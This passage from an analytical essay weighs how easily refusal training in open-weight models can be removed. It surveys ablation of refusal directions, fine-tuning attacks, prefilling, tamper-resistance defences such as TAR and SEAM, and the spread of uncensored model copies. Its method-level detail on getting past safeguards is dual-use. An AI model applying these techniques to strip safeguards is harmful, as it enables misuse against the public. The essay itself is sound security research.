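The 14B result clearly confirms step 2. The model had refused every time, but after the edit it completed the task nearly every time. The edit only deletes a component, so it cannot have taught the model how to do the task. By contrast, removing refusal couldn't help the 3B model much, because refusal was never what limited it.

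The edit itself is unlikely to have seriously damaged the small model. Carleo and colleagues rejected any edited model whose predictions on harmless text had noticeably worsened, and over 93 per cent of the code was still syntactically valid. A model can write valid code and still have become slightly worse at following a difficult instruction, but their explanation, that the 3B model lacks the skill, is more plausible.

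However, *Ablating Safety* (2026), which tested ways of removing refusals for security work, found that projecting out a direction (ablation) can lower performance on the tasks. A light form of fine-tuning raised the mean security score from 0.46 to 0.87. Some of that rise may not be capability the refusals had hidden, because fine-tuning, unlike ablation, can also teach a model new skills. A large gain after fine-tuning is therefore weaker evidence for step 2 than a similar gain after ablation would be.

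### Comparing with the model before it learned to refuse

Most of these experiments compare an attacked model with the same model still refusing. Step 2 is about a different comparison, between the attacked model and the model before refusal training. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) makes that comparison by teaching models to refuse harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, and then attacking them. A jailbreak is any method, usually a prompt, of getting past a refusal. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost, counting only the cases in which the attack got an answer:

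jailbreak tax = (accuracy before refusal training − accuracy after the attack) ÷ accuracy before refusal training

If a model originally solved 80 per cent of the problems and solves 60 per cent of those it answers under attack, it has lost 20 of its 80 points, a tax of 25 per cent. The worst attack on mathematics had a tax of 92 per cent. But the loss varied widely from attack to attack, and an attack that disguises a question can make it harder to understand, so a high tax does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the knowledge. If it had, that would be a serious problem for step 2.

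*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) supports that explanation. It tested 28 jailbreaks on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using five benchmarks. More capable models lost less accuracy under nearly every jailbreak, and steep losses began where a model could no longer decode the disguised question. Averaged over all 28 jailbreaks, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking still scored higher on every benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. These losses come from the jailbreak prompts, whereas a host who ablates the refusal direction can ask the question in plain words.

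Intervening on a model's activations can make its answers worse. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) trained models to state the intention behind a request before answering it. Ablation worked poorly against these models, so the researchers used a cruder intervention that subtracts a fixed vector from the activations. It got past many refusals but also made the answers worse. On 300 biology questions from WMDP, the specially trained Llama model's accuracy fell from 70.3 to 60.7 per cent. Ablation did not reduce the ordinary Llama model's accuracy, which went from 70.7 to 74.3 per cent, a rise small enough to be chance.

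Yeo and colleagues present the loss as a modest benefit of their defence, since an attacker ends up with a less reliable model. Their experiment can't quite establish that, because the two models received different interventions, and the ordinary model might have lost as much if it had received the cruder one.

### Where the losses come from

Their figures do allow a rough accounting. The wrong answers of an attacked model have three possible sources:

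wrong after the attack = wrong before the training + added by the training + added by the intervention

For the Llama model, in percentage points, this gives

biology: 39.3 = 29.3 + 0.4 + 9.6

chemistry: 58.7 = 43.3 + 9.7 + 5.7

In biology, nearly all the added errors came from the intervention. In chemistry, most came from the training, which had lowered accuracy from 56.7 to 47.0 per cent before anyone attacked the model. That 9.7-point drop is the clearest sign in any of these studies that safety training can reduce what a model gets right. It may overstate the loss, because refusing a chemistry question also counts as an error. The other five comparisons (two in Llama and three in Qwen) show drops of 3.3 points or less. The ordinary Llama model had already been through Meta's refusal training, so any harm from that training would be miscounted as knowledge the model never had.

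The causes of the other losses are clearer. Trivia answers got worse because fine-tuning damaged the models, since ablating the same models mostly avoided the decline. Most of the jailbreak tax also appears to be damage from the attack. The 3B coding model almost certainly failed because it never had the skill, as did small models on most of the WMDP questions they got wrong both before and after ablation.

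With the ordinary refusal training in these open models, then, step 2 is well supported for stored knowledge and short tasks. Researchers have tested it much less on long practical work, where a small loss at each stage could add up. Arditi and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to larger or later models.

When a crude intervention damages a model, the damage stops an attacker only until someone finds a gentler intervention. No intervention would help the host of the 3B model, who would have to train it further or download a more capable one.

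## How much an attacker needs to know

Step 4 of the argument, the search claim, depends on what attackers know. One objection is that being able to set any value in a model is useless to someone who doesn't know which value to set, and most people who might misuse a model are not researchers. A trained refusal could therefore still stop most of them, even if an expert could get past it quickly.

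### Four kinds of knowledge

An attacker may lack the skill to run a published method, knowledge of which defence the developer used, a copy of the model without its protections, or the ability to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The argument that control over inference defeats every trained refusal does not require an attacker to have all four.

Removing a model's refusals still takes some skill, but much less than it used to. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), people who removed refusals before November 2025 needed a working knowledge of a transformer's internals. A free tool then reduced the work to a single command. The Financial Times used the tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware (report also published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*,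 2026). The edited model answered questions that the original had refused, but the newspaper did not report whether the answers were right.

An attacker gains little from knowing which defence the developer used if the model has only ordinary refusal training. The attacker can estimate a refusal direction from the released model's own activations and ablate it, and Arditi and colleagues found such directions in all 13 of the models they studied with the same general method. Knowing the defence becomes important if the developer has added an unusual one. Against *INSEP*, which reportedly resists ordinary ablation, an attacker following a standard procedure might give up, while an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and adjusts to it, would try something else.

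Ablation doesn't require a copy of the unprotected model either, though some attackers have one. TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* reported that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K2 model in two versions, one trained for chat and a base version for people who want complete control over fine-tuning. An attacker could avoid the chat version's refusals by starting from the base version, but would have to train it to follow instructions.

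Attackers can see that an edit has stopped the refusals even if they can't check the answers. Since ablation hardly affects accuracy on short questions, a novice can probably trust an ablated model about as much as the original model. But a long procedure gives a novice more chances to follow a mistake without noticing. These last two kinds of knowledge matter more against defences that falsify answers or that depend on the attacker lacking the original model.

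### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in the nineteenth century, held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a secret that the users can change. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle well beyond ciphers, and it is the standard objection to defences that rely on attackers not knowing how they work.

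The principle is a rule for designers and doesn't show that every attacker knows the design or that secret designs always fail. The Dark Reading opinion article *Adversarial Transferability and the Death of Security-by-Obscurity in the Age of AI* describes a dispute among security specialists, some of whom defend secrecy as an extra layer on top of proper measures. The writer considers secrecy meaningless for defending AI systems.

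That seems too strong for a model on a company's own servers, where the company can watch for probing and change its defences. It is closer to the truth for released weights. Everything that produces an ordinary refusal is in the file, and no secret key protects it. An attacker can study the file for as long as they like without the developer noticing. Any secret about the defence would have to stay secret for as long as people use the model, and one person who works it out can publish it.

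The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* notes that safeguards are also harder to update once a model's files have spread. The developer can put a better defence into its next model, but people can keep using the old one. Tests of the safeguards therefore have to happen before release to affect the decision to release the model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before its release. A developer that skips such tests has to guess how much skill an attacker needs to get past its safeguards.

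### One person edits and others download

Once one skilled person uploads an edited model, everyone else only needs to find the file and run it. The door-lock comparison leaves this out because it assumes that each burglar has to open the lock alone.

People were already dividing the work this way several years ago. In *Malla*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) studied AI services that vendors offered for malicious purposes and identified eight language models behind them. The vendors had often just wrapped a ready-made model in a service. At least four of the models would generate harmful content without filtering. Two of those were open models that anyone could download from Hugging Face, and the other two were older OpenAI models, which were better at writing malicious code and phishing emails.

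10a Labs found the same division of labour on a much larger scale. It counted 3,471 original edited models that people published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies in compressed formats, many of which run on home computers. At least 1,055 accounts made originals and at least 1,011 repackaged them, but only 24 per cent of the makers also repackaged models. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals. Removing an original leaves its copies available, because they are under separate accounts and some are on other sites.

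Someone who uses an edited copy of a model doesn't need to know anything about refusal directions, and may not have to install the model. 10a Labs found 110 software projects that mention a connection to the messaging app Telegram, where a user can type to a bot. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers edited versions of open models such as GLM-5.3 through a web browser, so its customers need no skill or hardware. A service like this again has an operator who could turn customers away, though the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

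Redistribution therefore makes up for the first three kinds of missing knowledge, but it can't give a user the ability to tell whether the model's answers are correct.

### How many edited models there are

Several groups have tried to count these models on Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used machine learning to pick out uncensored models from more than 700,000. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched for telltale words in names, tags and descriptions. More recent numbers appear in two news reports, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* and Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

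| Source | Date of count | What the source counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 2025 | Models that a classifier judged uncensored | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching keywords | 8,608 |
| Casper | Late 2025 | Search results for "uncensored" or "abliterated" | About 7,000 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals and repackaged copies | 11,635 |
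| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged with one of three words for missing safeguards | Over 6,500 |

The column of numbers does not show a trend, because each source counted something different. NPR's figure covers only abliterated models. There were about 600 of these in 2024, so that category did grow roughly tenfold. Keyword searches can miss edited models whose names lack the keywords and include models that still refuse. Sokhansanj's keywords, for instance, included "roleplay". 10a Labs had a language model sort its search results once and did not measure the error rate.

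Downloads are even harder to interpret. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million for his 8,608 repositories. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 per model, which implies about 179 million, four times as many. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people these downloads represent, and someone who sets up the same model on a new machine may be counted twice. For comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary small model, had 38.4 million downloads when Sokhansanj collected his data. Edited models are easy to find, but they make up a small share of downloads.

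The maker of the one-command tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads. 10a Labs' monthly rates imply only about 800 originals from the tool by early March. The larger figure may include repackaged copies, or production may have risen very quickly in the spring.

None of this measures misuse. Outsiders can't monitor a model on a private computer, and NPR's evidence is anecdotal. It includes a post on a cybercrime forum recommending the tool to someone who wanted help with scam calls. 10a Labs examined 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend edited models and classified 25 per cent as explicitly malicious. The rest, which included general chatbots, security tools and document-processing programs, could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

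### What friction still does

10a Labs' figures are also the best evidence for the objection, because they suggest that lack of skill did hold people back. In the 22 months before the one-command tool appeared, people published about 89 new edited models a month. In the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of accounts that had made at least one rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. The tool can't explain the whole increase, because it accounted for only a little over half of the new models. The remaining 155 or so a month, which were made by other methods or are of unknown origin, are still well above the earlier average. But hundreds of people began making edited models once it took a single command, and some of them presumably couldn't or wouldn't have done so before.

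Users seem to respond to convenience as well. The number of new GitHub projects built on edited models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise started before the tool came out. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, a program and model library that lets people install a model with one command. In their instructions, 43 per cent of the projects mention Ollama, and only 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. This suggests that small inconveniences put off even people who want an edited model, though the timing doesn't prove that Ollama caused the rise.

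Hosting sites could add some of those inconveniences deliberately. Three accounts produced 52 per cent of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs found, and 20 accounts served 85.8 per cent of the downloads Sokhansanj could track. Removing those accounts would make edited models harder for casual users to find, although determined users could still exchange copies privately. Hugging Face has done little of this. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that the site had flagged 16.5 per cent of the uncensored models as violating its content policy, and Stokel-Walker reports that it removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others up.

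The largest models are also hard to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Hosting it requires a server with several graphics processors. Most edited models are far smaller. In 10a Labs' data, 41 per cent have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, making them small enough for home computers but usually less capable. Counts of edited models therefore exaggerate how widely the most dangerous capabilities have spread. However, size does little to stop a well-equipped group. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* includes ablation experiments on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. If such a group offers the edited model as a service, its customers can use it without their own server.

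Friction can be useful even if it only delays misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models in capability. If experts needed six months to remove the refusals from each new release, defenders could use that time to fix software flaws or prepare in other ways. Current delays appear to be far shorter. The toolmaker told the Financial Times that he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

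He could work that fast because the same method works on many models. One account used the tool on models from 72 different base families in 79 days, so new releases evidently don't usually require new expert work. Microsoft's Phi family may be an exception. Its share of edited models fell from 3.5 to 1.4 per cent after March 2025, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, but he did not test this, and hobbyists may have preferred other models.

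If a developer found a defence that defeated the general tools, the objection would become stronger. Attackers would need an expert for each new model, though not for each user, and the delay would depend on how many experts were willing to do the work and how long it took them.

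## What it costs to find a working intervention

The time an expert needs to remove a refusal depends partly on how many interventions there are to try, but far more on how much the expert learns from each failure.

### Counting the attempts

Suppose a model has 40 components. Twenty produce the refusal, the other 20 provide the capability to answer, and the attacker doesn't know which are which. To get a correct answer, the attacker has to disable all the refusal components and none of the others, because the model refuses if even one refusal component stays on and answers incorrectly if even one capability component is disabled.

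If the attacker can see only complete success, every wrong set of 20 looks the same as every other. The number of possible sets is

40! ÷ (20! × 20!) = 137,846,528,820

or about 1.4 × 10¹¹. At one test a second, trying them all would take about 4,400 years, and the attacker would need half that time on average.

Now suppose that disabling each refusal component on its own weakens the refusal a little, while disabling a capability component doesn't. The attacker can then find the refusal components by disabling the components one at a time, which takes 40 tests, or 40 seconds.

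This shortcut fails if the components back one another up. If any one refusal component can produce a full refusal alone, disabling one changes nothing, because the other 19 still work. The attacker can instead disable all 40 components and restore them one at a time. Restoring any refusal component brings the refusal back, so 40 tests are again enough. Real components interact in more complicated ways. Phi-4-mini, which kept refusing after Frank ablated its gate head, may well contain backups that neither procedure would separate cleanly. But a large number of components makes the search long only if each test gives the attacker very little information.

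### Why a refusal gives feedback

A refusal is useful to a developer only if the model refuses when ordinary users ask for something harmful. Attackers already have such requests or can copy several hundred from public test sets, so they can trigger the refusal whenever they like and check whether each change has weakened it.

An attacker can also judge a change without waiting for a full answer, by measuring the probability of a refusal's opening word. That probability may fall from 0.99 to 0.90 while the model still refuses every request, which shows that the last change helped.

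The attacker gets the rest of the feedback from harmless requests. If an edited model starts getting ordinary questions wrong, the edit has damaged something the attacker wanted to keep. This test is only a substitute for checking the dangerous answers directly.

Estimating a refusal direction uses the same feedback more efficiently. In the usual method, the attacker averages the activations over harmful requests, does the same for harmless ones, and subtracts one average from the other. This takes a few hundred runs and no trial and error. The attacker then has to find which layer to apply the result at and how strongly. An attacker gets no such feedback from a lock that depends on a secret pattern, because a nearly correct guess looks no better than a random one.

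### Defences that make fine-tuning fail

Developers can try to make attacks harder, and most research on this has focused on attackers who fine-tune the model. TAR and SEAM are two of the best-known defences.

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). During training, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for several steps, then measures how much more likely the copy is to give harmful replies than refusals. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will be more likely to refuse. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were. If this works, an attacker will find it hard to produce harmful behaviour by fine-tuning the released model.

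SEAM is a self-destructing defence. It relies on gradients, which are lists of how much the model's error on some text would rise if each weight increased slightly. Fine-tuning moves the weights a small step against the gradient. If an attacker takes a step of size η to reduce the error on harmful text, the error on ordinary text changes by about

change in ordinary error ≈ −η × (ordinary gradient · harmful gradient)

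SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposing directions, which makes their dot product negative and the change in ordinary error positive. For example, with gradients of (3, 0) and (−2, 0), the dot product is −6, and a step of 0.1 raises the ordinary error by 0.6. The model therefore gets worse at everything else as it gets better at harmful text. An attacker might try to avoid this by including ordinary text in the fine-tuning data, so that each step also has to preserve the model's general abilities.

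Both defences work by changing what further training does to the model. An attacker who ablates a refusal direction does no further training.

### What ablation does to these defences

Kuo and colleagues tested ablation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with and without the two defences, using harmful requests from three public test sets. They ablated one layer at a time, trying three strengths in each of the 32 layers, for 96 configurations. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, before and after ablation.

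| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 or 68 | 29 → 33 or 77 |

SEAM evidently did little to stop ablation. TAR did more, but how much more is unclear, because the paper's text in October 2026 still gave two different figures for TAR on each of AdvBench and HarmBench. The higher HarmBench figure is easier to believe, because Kuo and colleagues report in the same table as the 77 per cent figure that 20 configurations picked at random succeeded on 66 per cent of requests, and a search of all 96 cannot do worse than a search of 20 of them.

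In a separate experiment with BeaverTails requests and a different judge model, ablation succeeded 83 per cent of the time against TAR, 98 per cent against SEAM and 99 per cent against the undefended model. So TAR's advantage over no defence could range from 16 to 59 points, depending on the judge and the requests.

These rates count a request as answered if any of the 96 configurations got an answer. Someone working alone could do the same, by running every configuration and keeping the best reply. It would be less practical for people who share an edited model, since an edited file normally contains one configuration. Kuo and colleagues therefore also measured smaller searches. These are the results for BeaverTails:

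| Configurations tried | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1, picked at random | 4% | 5% |
| 1, picked on validation data | 58% | 6% |
| 10, picked on validation data | 70% | 15% |
| All 96 | 73% | 26% |

Validation data here means a separate set of requests on which the attacker first tests the configurations. Against SEAM, using it to pick a single configuration raised success from 4 to 58 per cent. Across the three test sets and both defences, ten configurations picked this way achieved on average 85 per cent of the full result. They achieved nearly all of it against SEAM, but between 58 and 79 per cent against TAR. TAR seems to make different requests need different interventions, which makes it harder to produce one file that answers everything.

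Some of TAR's resistance may come from damage to the model, which scored 47.4 per cent on MMLU with TAR, 63.0 with SEAM and 68.0 with no defence. TAR also protected some models much better than others. Among models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, ablation succeeded against TAR on 16 per cent of requests in Llama, 26 in Qwen and 76 in Gemma.

Attackers can also combine methods that take little effort. One is prefilling, in which the host writes the first few words of a compliant reply and lets the model continue. On a 3B Llama model with SEAM, prefilling alone succeeded on 20 per cent of BeaverTails requests and ablation alone on 41 per cent, but the two together succeeded on 80 per cent.

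Kuo and colleagues' own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning, applies TAR's idea to ablation. The developer ablates the model during training and adjusts the weights so that harmful text is improbable even after ablation. On a small Gemma model, this lowered the success rate of ablation from 93 to 49 per cent but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0 to 11 per cent. They tested it with the same search as before, so an adaptive attacker might succeed more often. Used alone, the defence gave no protection against fine-tuning, which succeeded about 77 per cent of the time on the 8B Llama model with or without it.

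*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar conclusion from three other models: an ordinary 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, a small Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard, and a small model whose developers had included safety in its pretraining. Combining malicious system prompts with prefilling substantially raised the rate of harmful replies, as did ablating refusal directions. Neither attack requires training, so fine-tuning tests alone can't show that a defence is tamper-resistant.

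### Whether newer models cost more to attack

Better refusal training might make working interventions harder to find over time, even if nobody designs a defence against them. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) is one method for removing refusals, and its developer has claimed that standard ablation works easily on older models but often fails on the latest. ARA adjusts selected weight matrices, without estimating a refusal direction, until the model processes harmful requests much as it does harmless ones, while its outputs for harmless requests stay close to the original.

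Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested the claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. He gave every method 100 trials per model and limited how far an edit could shift the model's predictions on harmless prompts. He then gave each edited model 972 harmful requests not used in the search and had another model judge which replies were refusals. Before editing, the models refused between 56 and 90 per cent of these requests.

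In the table, the two "change" columns show the newer model's remaining refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. The direction-based figure is an average over three or four methods. The last two columns show the lowest refusal rate any method achieved.

| Older and newer model | Change, direction-based | Change, ARA | Lowest, older | Lowest, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9% | 14.0% |
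| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7% | 18.0% |

After direction-based removal, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 point below to 37 points above those of the older models. The OLMo result fits the developer's claim best, because the two original models refused about equally often and only the direction-based methods worked less well on the newer one. Gemma's increase after direction-based removal came entirely from malicious-code requests that Young had compiled himself, and the newer Gemma refused less often than the older one on the public test sets.

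For step 4, the last two columns matter more than the averages, because an attacker needs only one method that works. For example, Gemma-4-31B still refused 90 per cent of the requests after the simplest direction-based method, about the same as before, but fewer than 1 per cent after ARA. Someone who had tried only the first method would have concluded that the model was very hard to attack.

The Gemma and OLMo models are difficult to edit partly because of their architecture, which is unrelated to refusal training. They rescale a component's output before adding it to the residual stream, so editing the component's matrix doesn't completely remove the refusal direction. When Young corrected one method for the rescaling, refusals fell by a further 3 to 20 points, but on Gemma-4-31B the corrected edit also lowered the average score on five ability tests by 21 points.

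Young's figures come from a fixed budget and probably overstate how often a model would refuse a persistent attacker. His best edited versions of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B refused 14.0 and 10.8 per cent of requests, while edited versions that other people had published refused 1.4 and 0.7 per cent of the same requests. The average ability scores of those published versions were within a point of the original models' scores.

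He also ran ARA only once on each of the larger models, and the search is partly random. When he repeated every search on the smallest pair, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and ARA's 14.2-point increase disappeared. Of the changes in the table, only the direction-based one for OLMo clearly exceeded both of his estimates of this kind of variation.

On models of 22 to 32 billion parameters, a direction-based search took a median of 18 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor, and ARA took 81 minutes. At an assumed rental price of $5 an hour, the longer search costs less than $7. At that cost, an attacker can repeat a search that went badly and keep the best result, so the randomness of the searches helps them.

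### How the price depends on the attack

Other defences have looked hard to beat until someone else tested them. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) re-examined TAR and one other defence and found that small variations in the test, such as allowing randomness in the fine-tuning, could change the results drastically, sometimes enough to contradict the original claims. A defence that holds in one run may fail in the next, and an attacker can keep whichever run succeeds. Zhang, in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, likewise found that TAR made models more resistant to fine-tuning but still susceptible to it.

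*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Casper and colleagues that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

Hossain and colleagues tried to standardise such tests. They attacked 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had special defences, using eight kinds of fine-tuning and one attack on activations during inference. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and kept the one that produced the most harmful replies without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing the replies were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

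Without the limit on lost ability, the setting that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful also cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59 to 18 per cent, so the model would be of little use to an attacker.

TAR again did better than the rest, but again had a drawback. It lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18 per cent before any attack, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

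The most useful result for step 4 is that a defence called Booster protected a model only against weak fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues tried an attack with at most 64 training steps and 2 per cent harmful data. After they tuned Booster's settings, it reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, no version of Booster or TAR that they tried in this experiment kept the score below 0.82, so an attacker needs only a slightly longer attack to overcome Booster.

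Their single inference-time attack had a comparatively mild effect on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. This doesn't contradict Kuo and colleagues' results, because the attack perturbs the model's internal representations instead of ablating a refusal direction. The result does show that controlling inference is not always the easiest way to get past a model's refusals.

### What to compare the price with

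A price means little without the alternatives, since an attacker who wants a dangerous answer will take the cheapest route to it:

price of the answer = the lowest of (finding an intervention, fine-tuning the same model, using a weaker unprotected model, training a new one)

Suppose finding an intervention costs $7 and fine-tuning costs $200. If a defence raises the cost of finding an intervention to $10,000, the attacker can fine-tune instead and spend only $200. To raise the attacker's cost further, the developer must also make fine-tuning more expensive.

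A budget of $200 for fine-tuning is roughly realistic. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* reported in 2023 that removing that model's safety training took one graphics processor and less than $200. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. LoRA still works well on larger models. With 64 harmful examples, Hossain and colleagues brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a harmfulness score of 0.93. Fine-tuning takes more preparation than ablation, but neither would be a serious expense for an organised group.

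An attacker who switches to a weaker unprotected model mostly loses quality. In Dombrowski and colleagues' biology test, an ablated 8B Llama scored only 8 points below an ablated 70B model. If edited copies of the small model are freely available, even a perfect refusal in the large one would keep only those 8 points from an attacker. The gap between the two models could be much larger on longer tasks, and a refusal would then protect more. If the developer has also published the base version, as with Kimi K2, an attacker can use it without losing any knowledge, so hardening the chat version's refusals would achieve little.

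A safeguard doesn't need to make removing a refusal more expensive than training an equally capable model from scratch, because at that cost the release would already give an attacker no advantage. Nothing in these experiments suggests that removing any current refusal costs nearly that much.

On this evidence, step 4 is true of ordinary refusals in models of up to about 30 billion parameters, and it also seems true of SEAM. TAR is a partial exception for ablation, since no small set of interventions worked on most BeaverTails requests in the 8B Llama model, but attackers can fine-tune the model instead. These experiments cover only particular defences, and a developer might still build a refusal that gives misleading feedback or very little.

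### When a high price is enough

Security doesn't usually require making attacks impossible. Banks buy safes that a burglar could open with enough time, because they expect someone to notice first. An encryption key is secure if trying every key would cost more than the secret is worth. A trained refusal could be adequate in the same way, even if the existence claim is true. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* considers raising attackers' costs a worthwhile aim but warns against relying on the methods available so far.

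A released model differs from a safe in two ways. Nobody interrupts an attacker working on a private copy, so time alone is not much of an obstacle. Attackers can also split the cost by sharing an edited file. If a search costs $10,000 and 1,000 people share the cost and the result, each pays $10. To protect against ordinary users, the search must therefore cost more than the edited model is worth to all of them together, or to the one enthusiast who does the work unpaid.

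The effort needed to break a defence must also stay high as attacks improve, and the developer has to know how high it is. Each published figure is only an upper bound, since it records an attack that has already succeeded and a later one may take less effort. Estimates for the main encryption methods are backed by decades of failed attempts by mathematicians to find easier attacks. Most tamper-resistance defences are less than three years old, and several lost much of their apparent strength the first time other researchers tested them.

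Whether a high price is enough to prevent misuse also depends on the harm. Fraud and spam are worthwhile only if they are cheap, so even a modest price could reduce the total if each offender had to pay it separately. Sharing a working intervention removes most of that benefit. With a weapon that could kill large numbers of people, a single determined group may be enough to cause the harm, and it might willingly pay $10,000 or $1 million for real help. To deter such a group, the price has to be close to what the same help would cost elsewhere, whether from another model, hired experts or a model the group trains itself.

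## Refusal mechanisms that are hard to locate

An attacker who uses ablation must first find the refusal direction, and one objection to step 4 is that a developer could make this difficult. If the developer spreads the refusal through the network, ties it to computation the model needs, or hides it behind a false signal, the attacker may be unable to remove it without ruining the model.

### Spread, entangled and masked refusals

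A refusal is spread if many components or directions produce it, so that the model still refuses after the host removes a few of them. The host could remove all of them, so an intervention that works still exists. Spreading a refusal therefore counts against the search claim but not the existence claim.

A refusal is entangled if it shares parts with the computation of the answer, so that disabling it damages the answer too. Complete entanglement, where no intervention could separate the two, would be a much stronger defence. It would make step 2 false, because that step requires the weights to still compute the right answer once the refusal is disabled, and the existence claim would then fail.

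A refusal is masked if the attacker's usual measurement identifies something other than the mechanism that causes it. That mechanism may be small and easy to remove for anyone who knows where it is. Like spreading, masking is evidence against only the search claim.

Complete entanglement is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose the squaring network stores its answer and its refusal signal mixed together in two numbers:

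u = answer + signal

v = answer − signal

For the request 12, the answer is 144 and the signal is 100, so u is 244 and v is 44. Later the network recovers the answer as (u + v) ÷ 2 and the signal as (u − v) ÷ 2. A host who sets u to 0 gets an answer of 22 instead of 144. But a host who ablates the direction (1, −1), scaled to length 1, changes both u and v to 144, which removes the signal and keeps the answer. The refusal was therefore entangled with the answer only for a host limited to overwriting single numbers.

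A useful model also has to answer harmless questions close to the forbidden ones. The parts that answer ordinary chemistry questions must work when the refusal mechanism is inactive, which limits how much of the answering computation a developer can make dependent on that mechanism.

### One direction or many

Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction mediates refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) disputes this, using directions found from the model's behaviour rather than from the difference between average activations. The search starts from a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent towards three goals: ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

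Ablating directions found this way did less damage. Ablation had lowered scores most consistently on TruthfulQA. On that benchmark, ablating the usual direction cut Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised one cut it to 56.7. Across seven models, the optimised directions avoided about 40 per cent of the loss. So some of the apparent entanglement comes from estimating the direction imprecisely.

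Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of working directions. They describe each region as a cone, built from perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ of length 1:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone consists of every direction pointing up and to the right, such as (0.6, 0.8). The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although some directions in the larger cones worked poorly, especially in small models.

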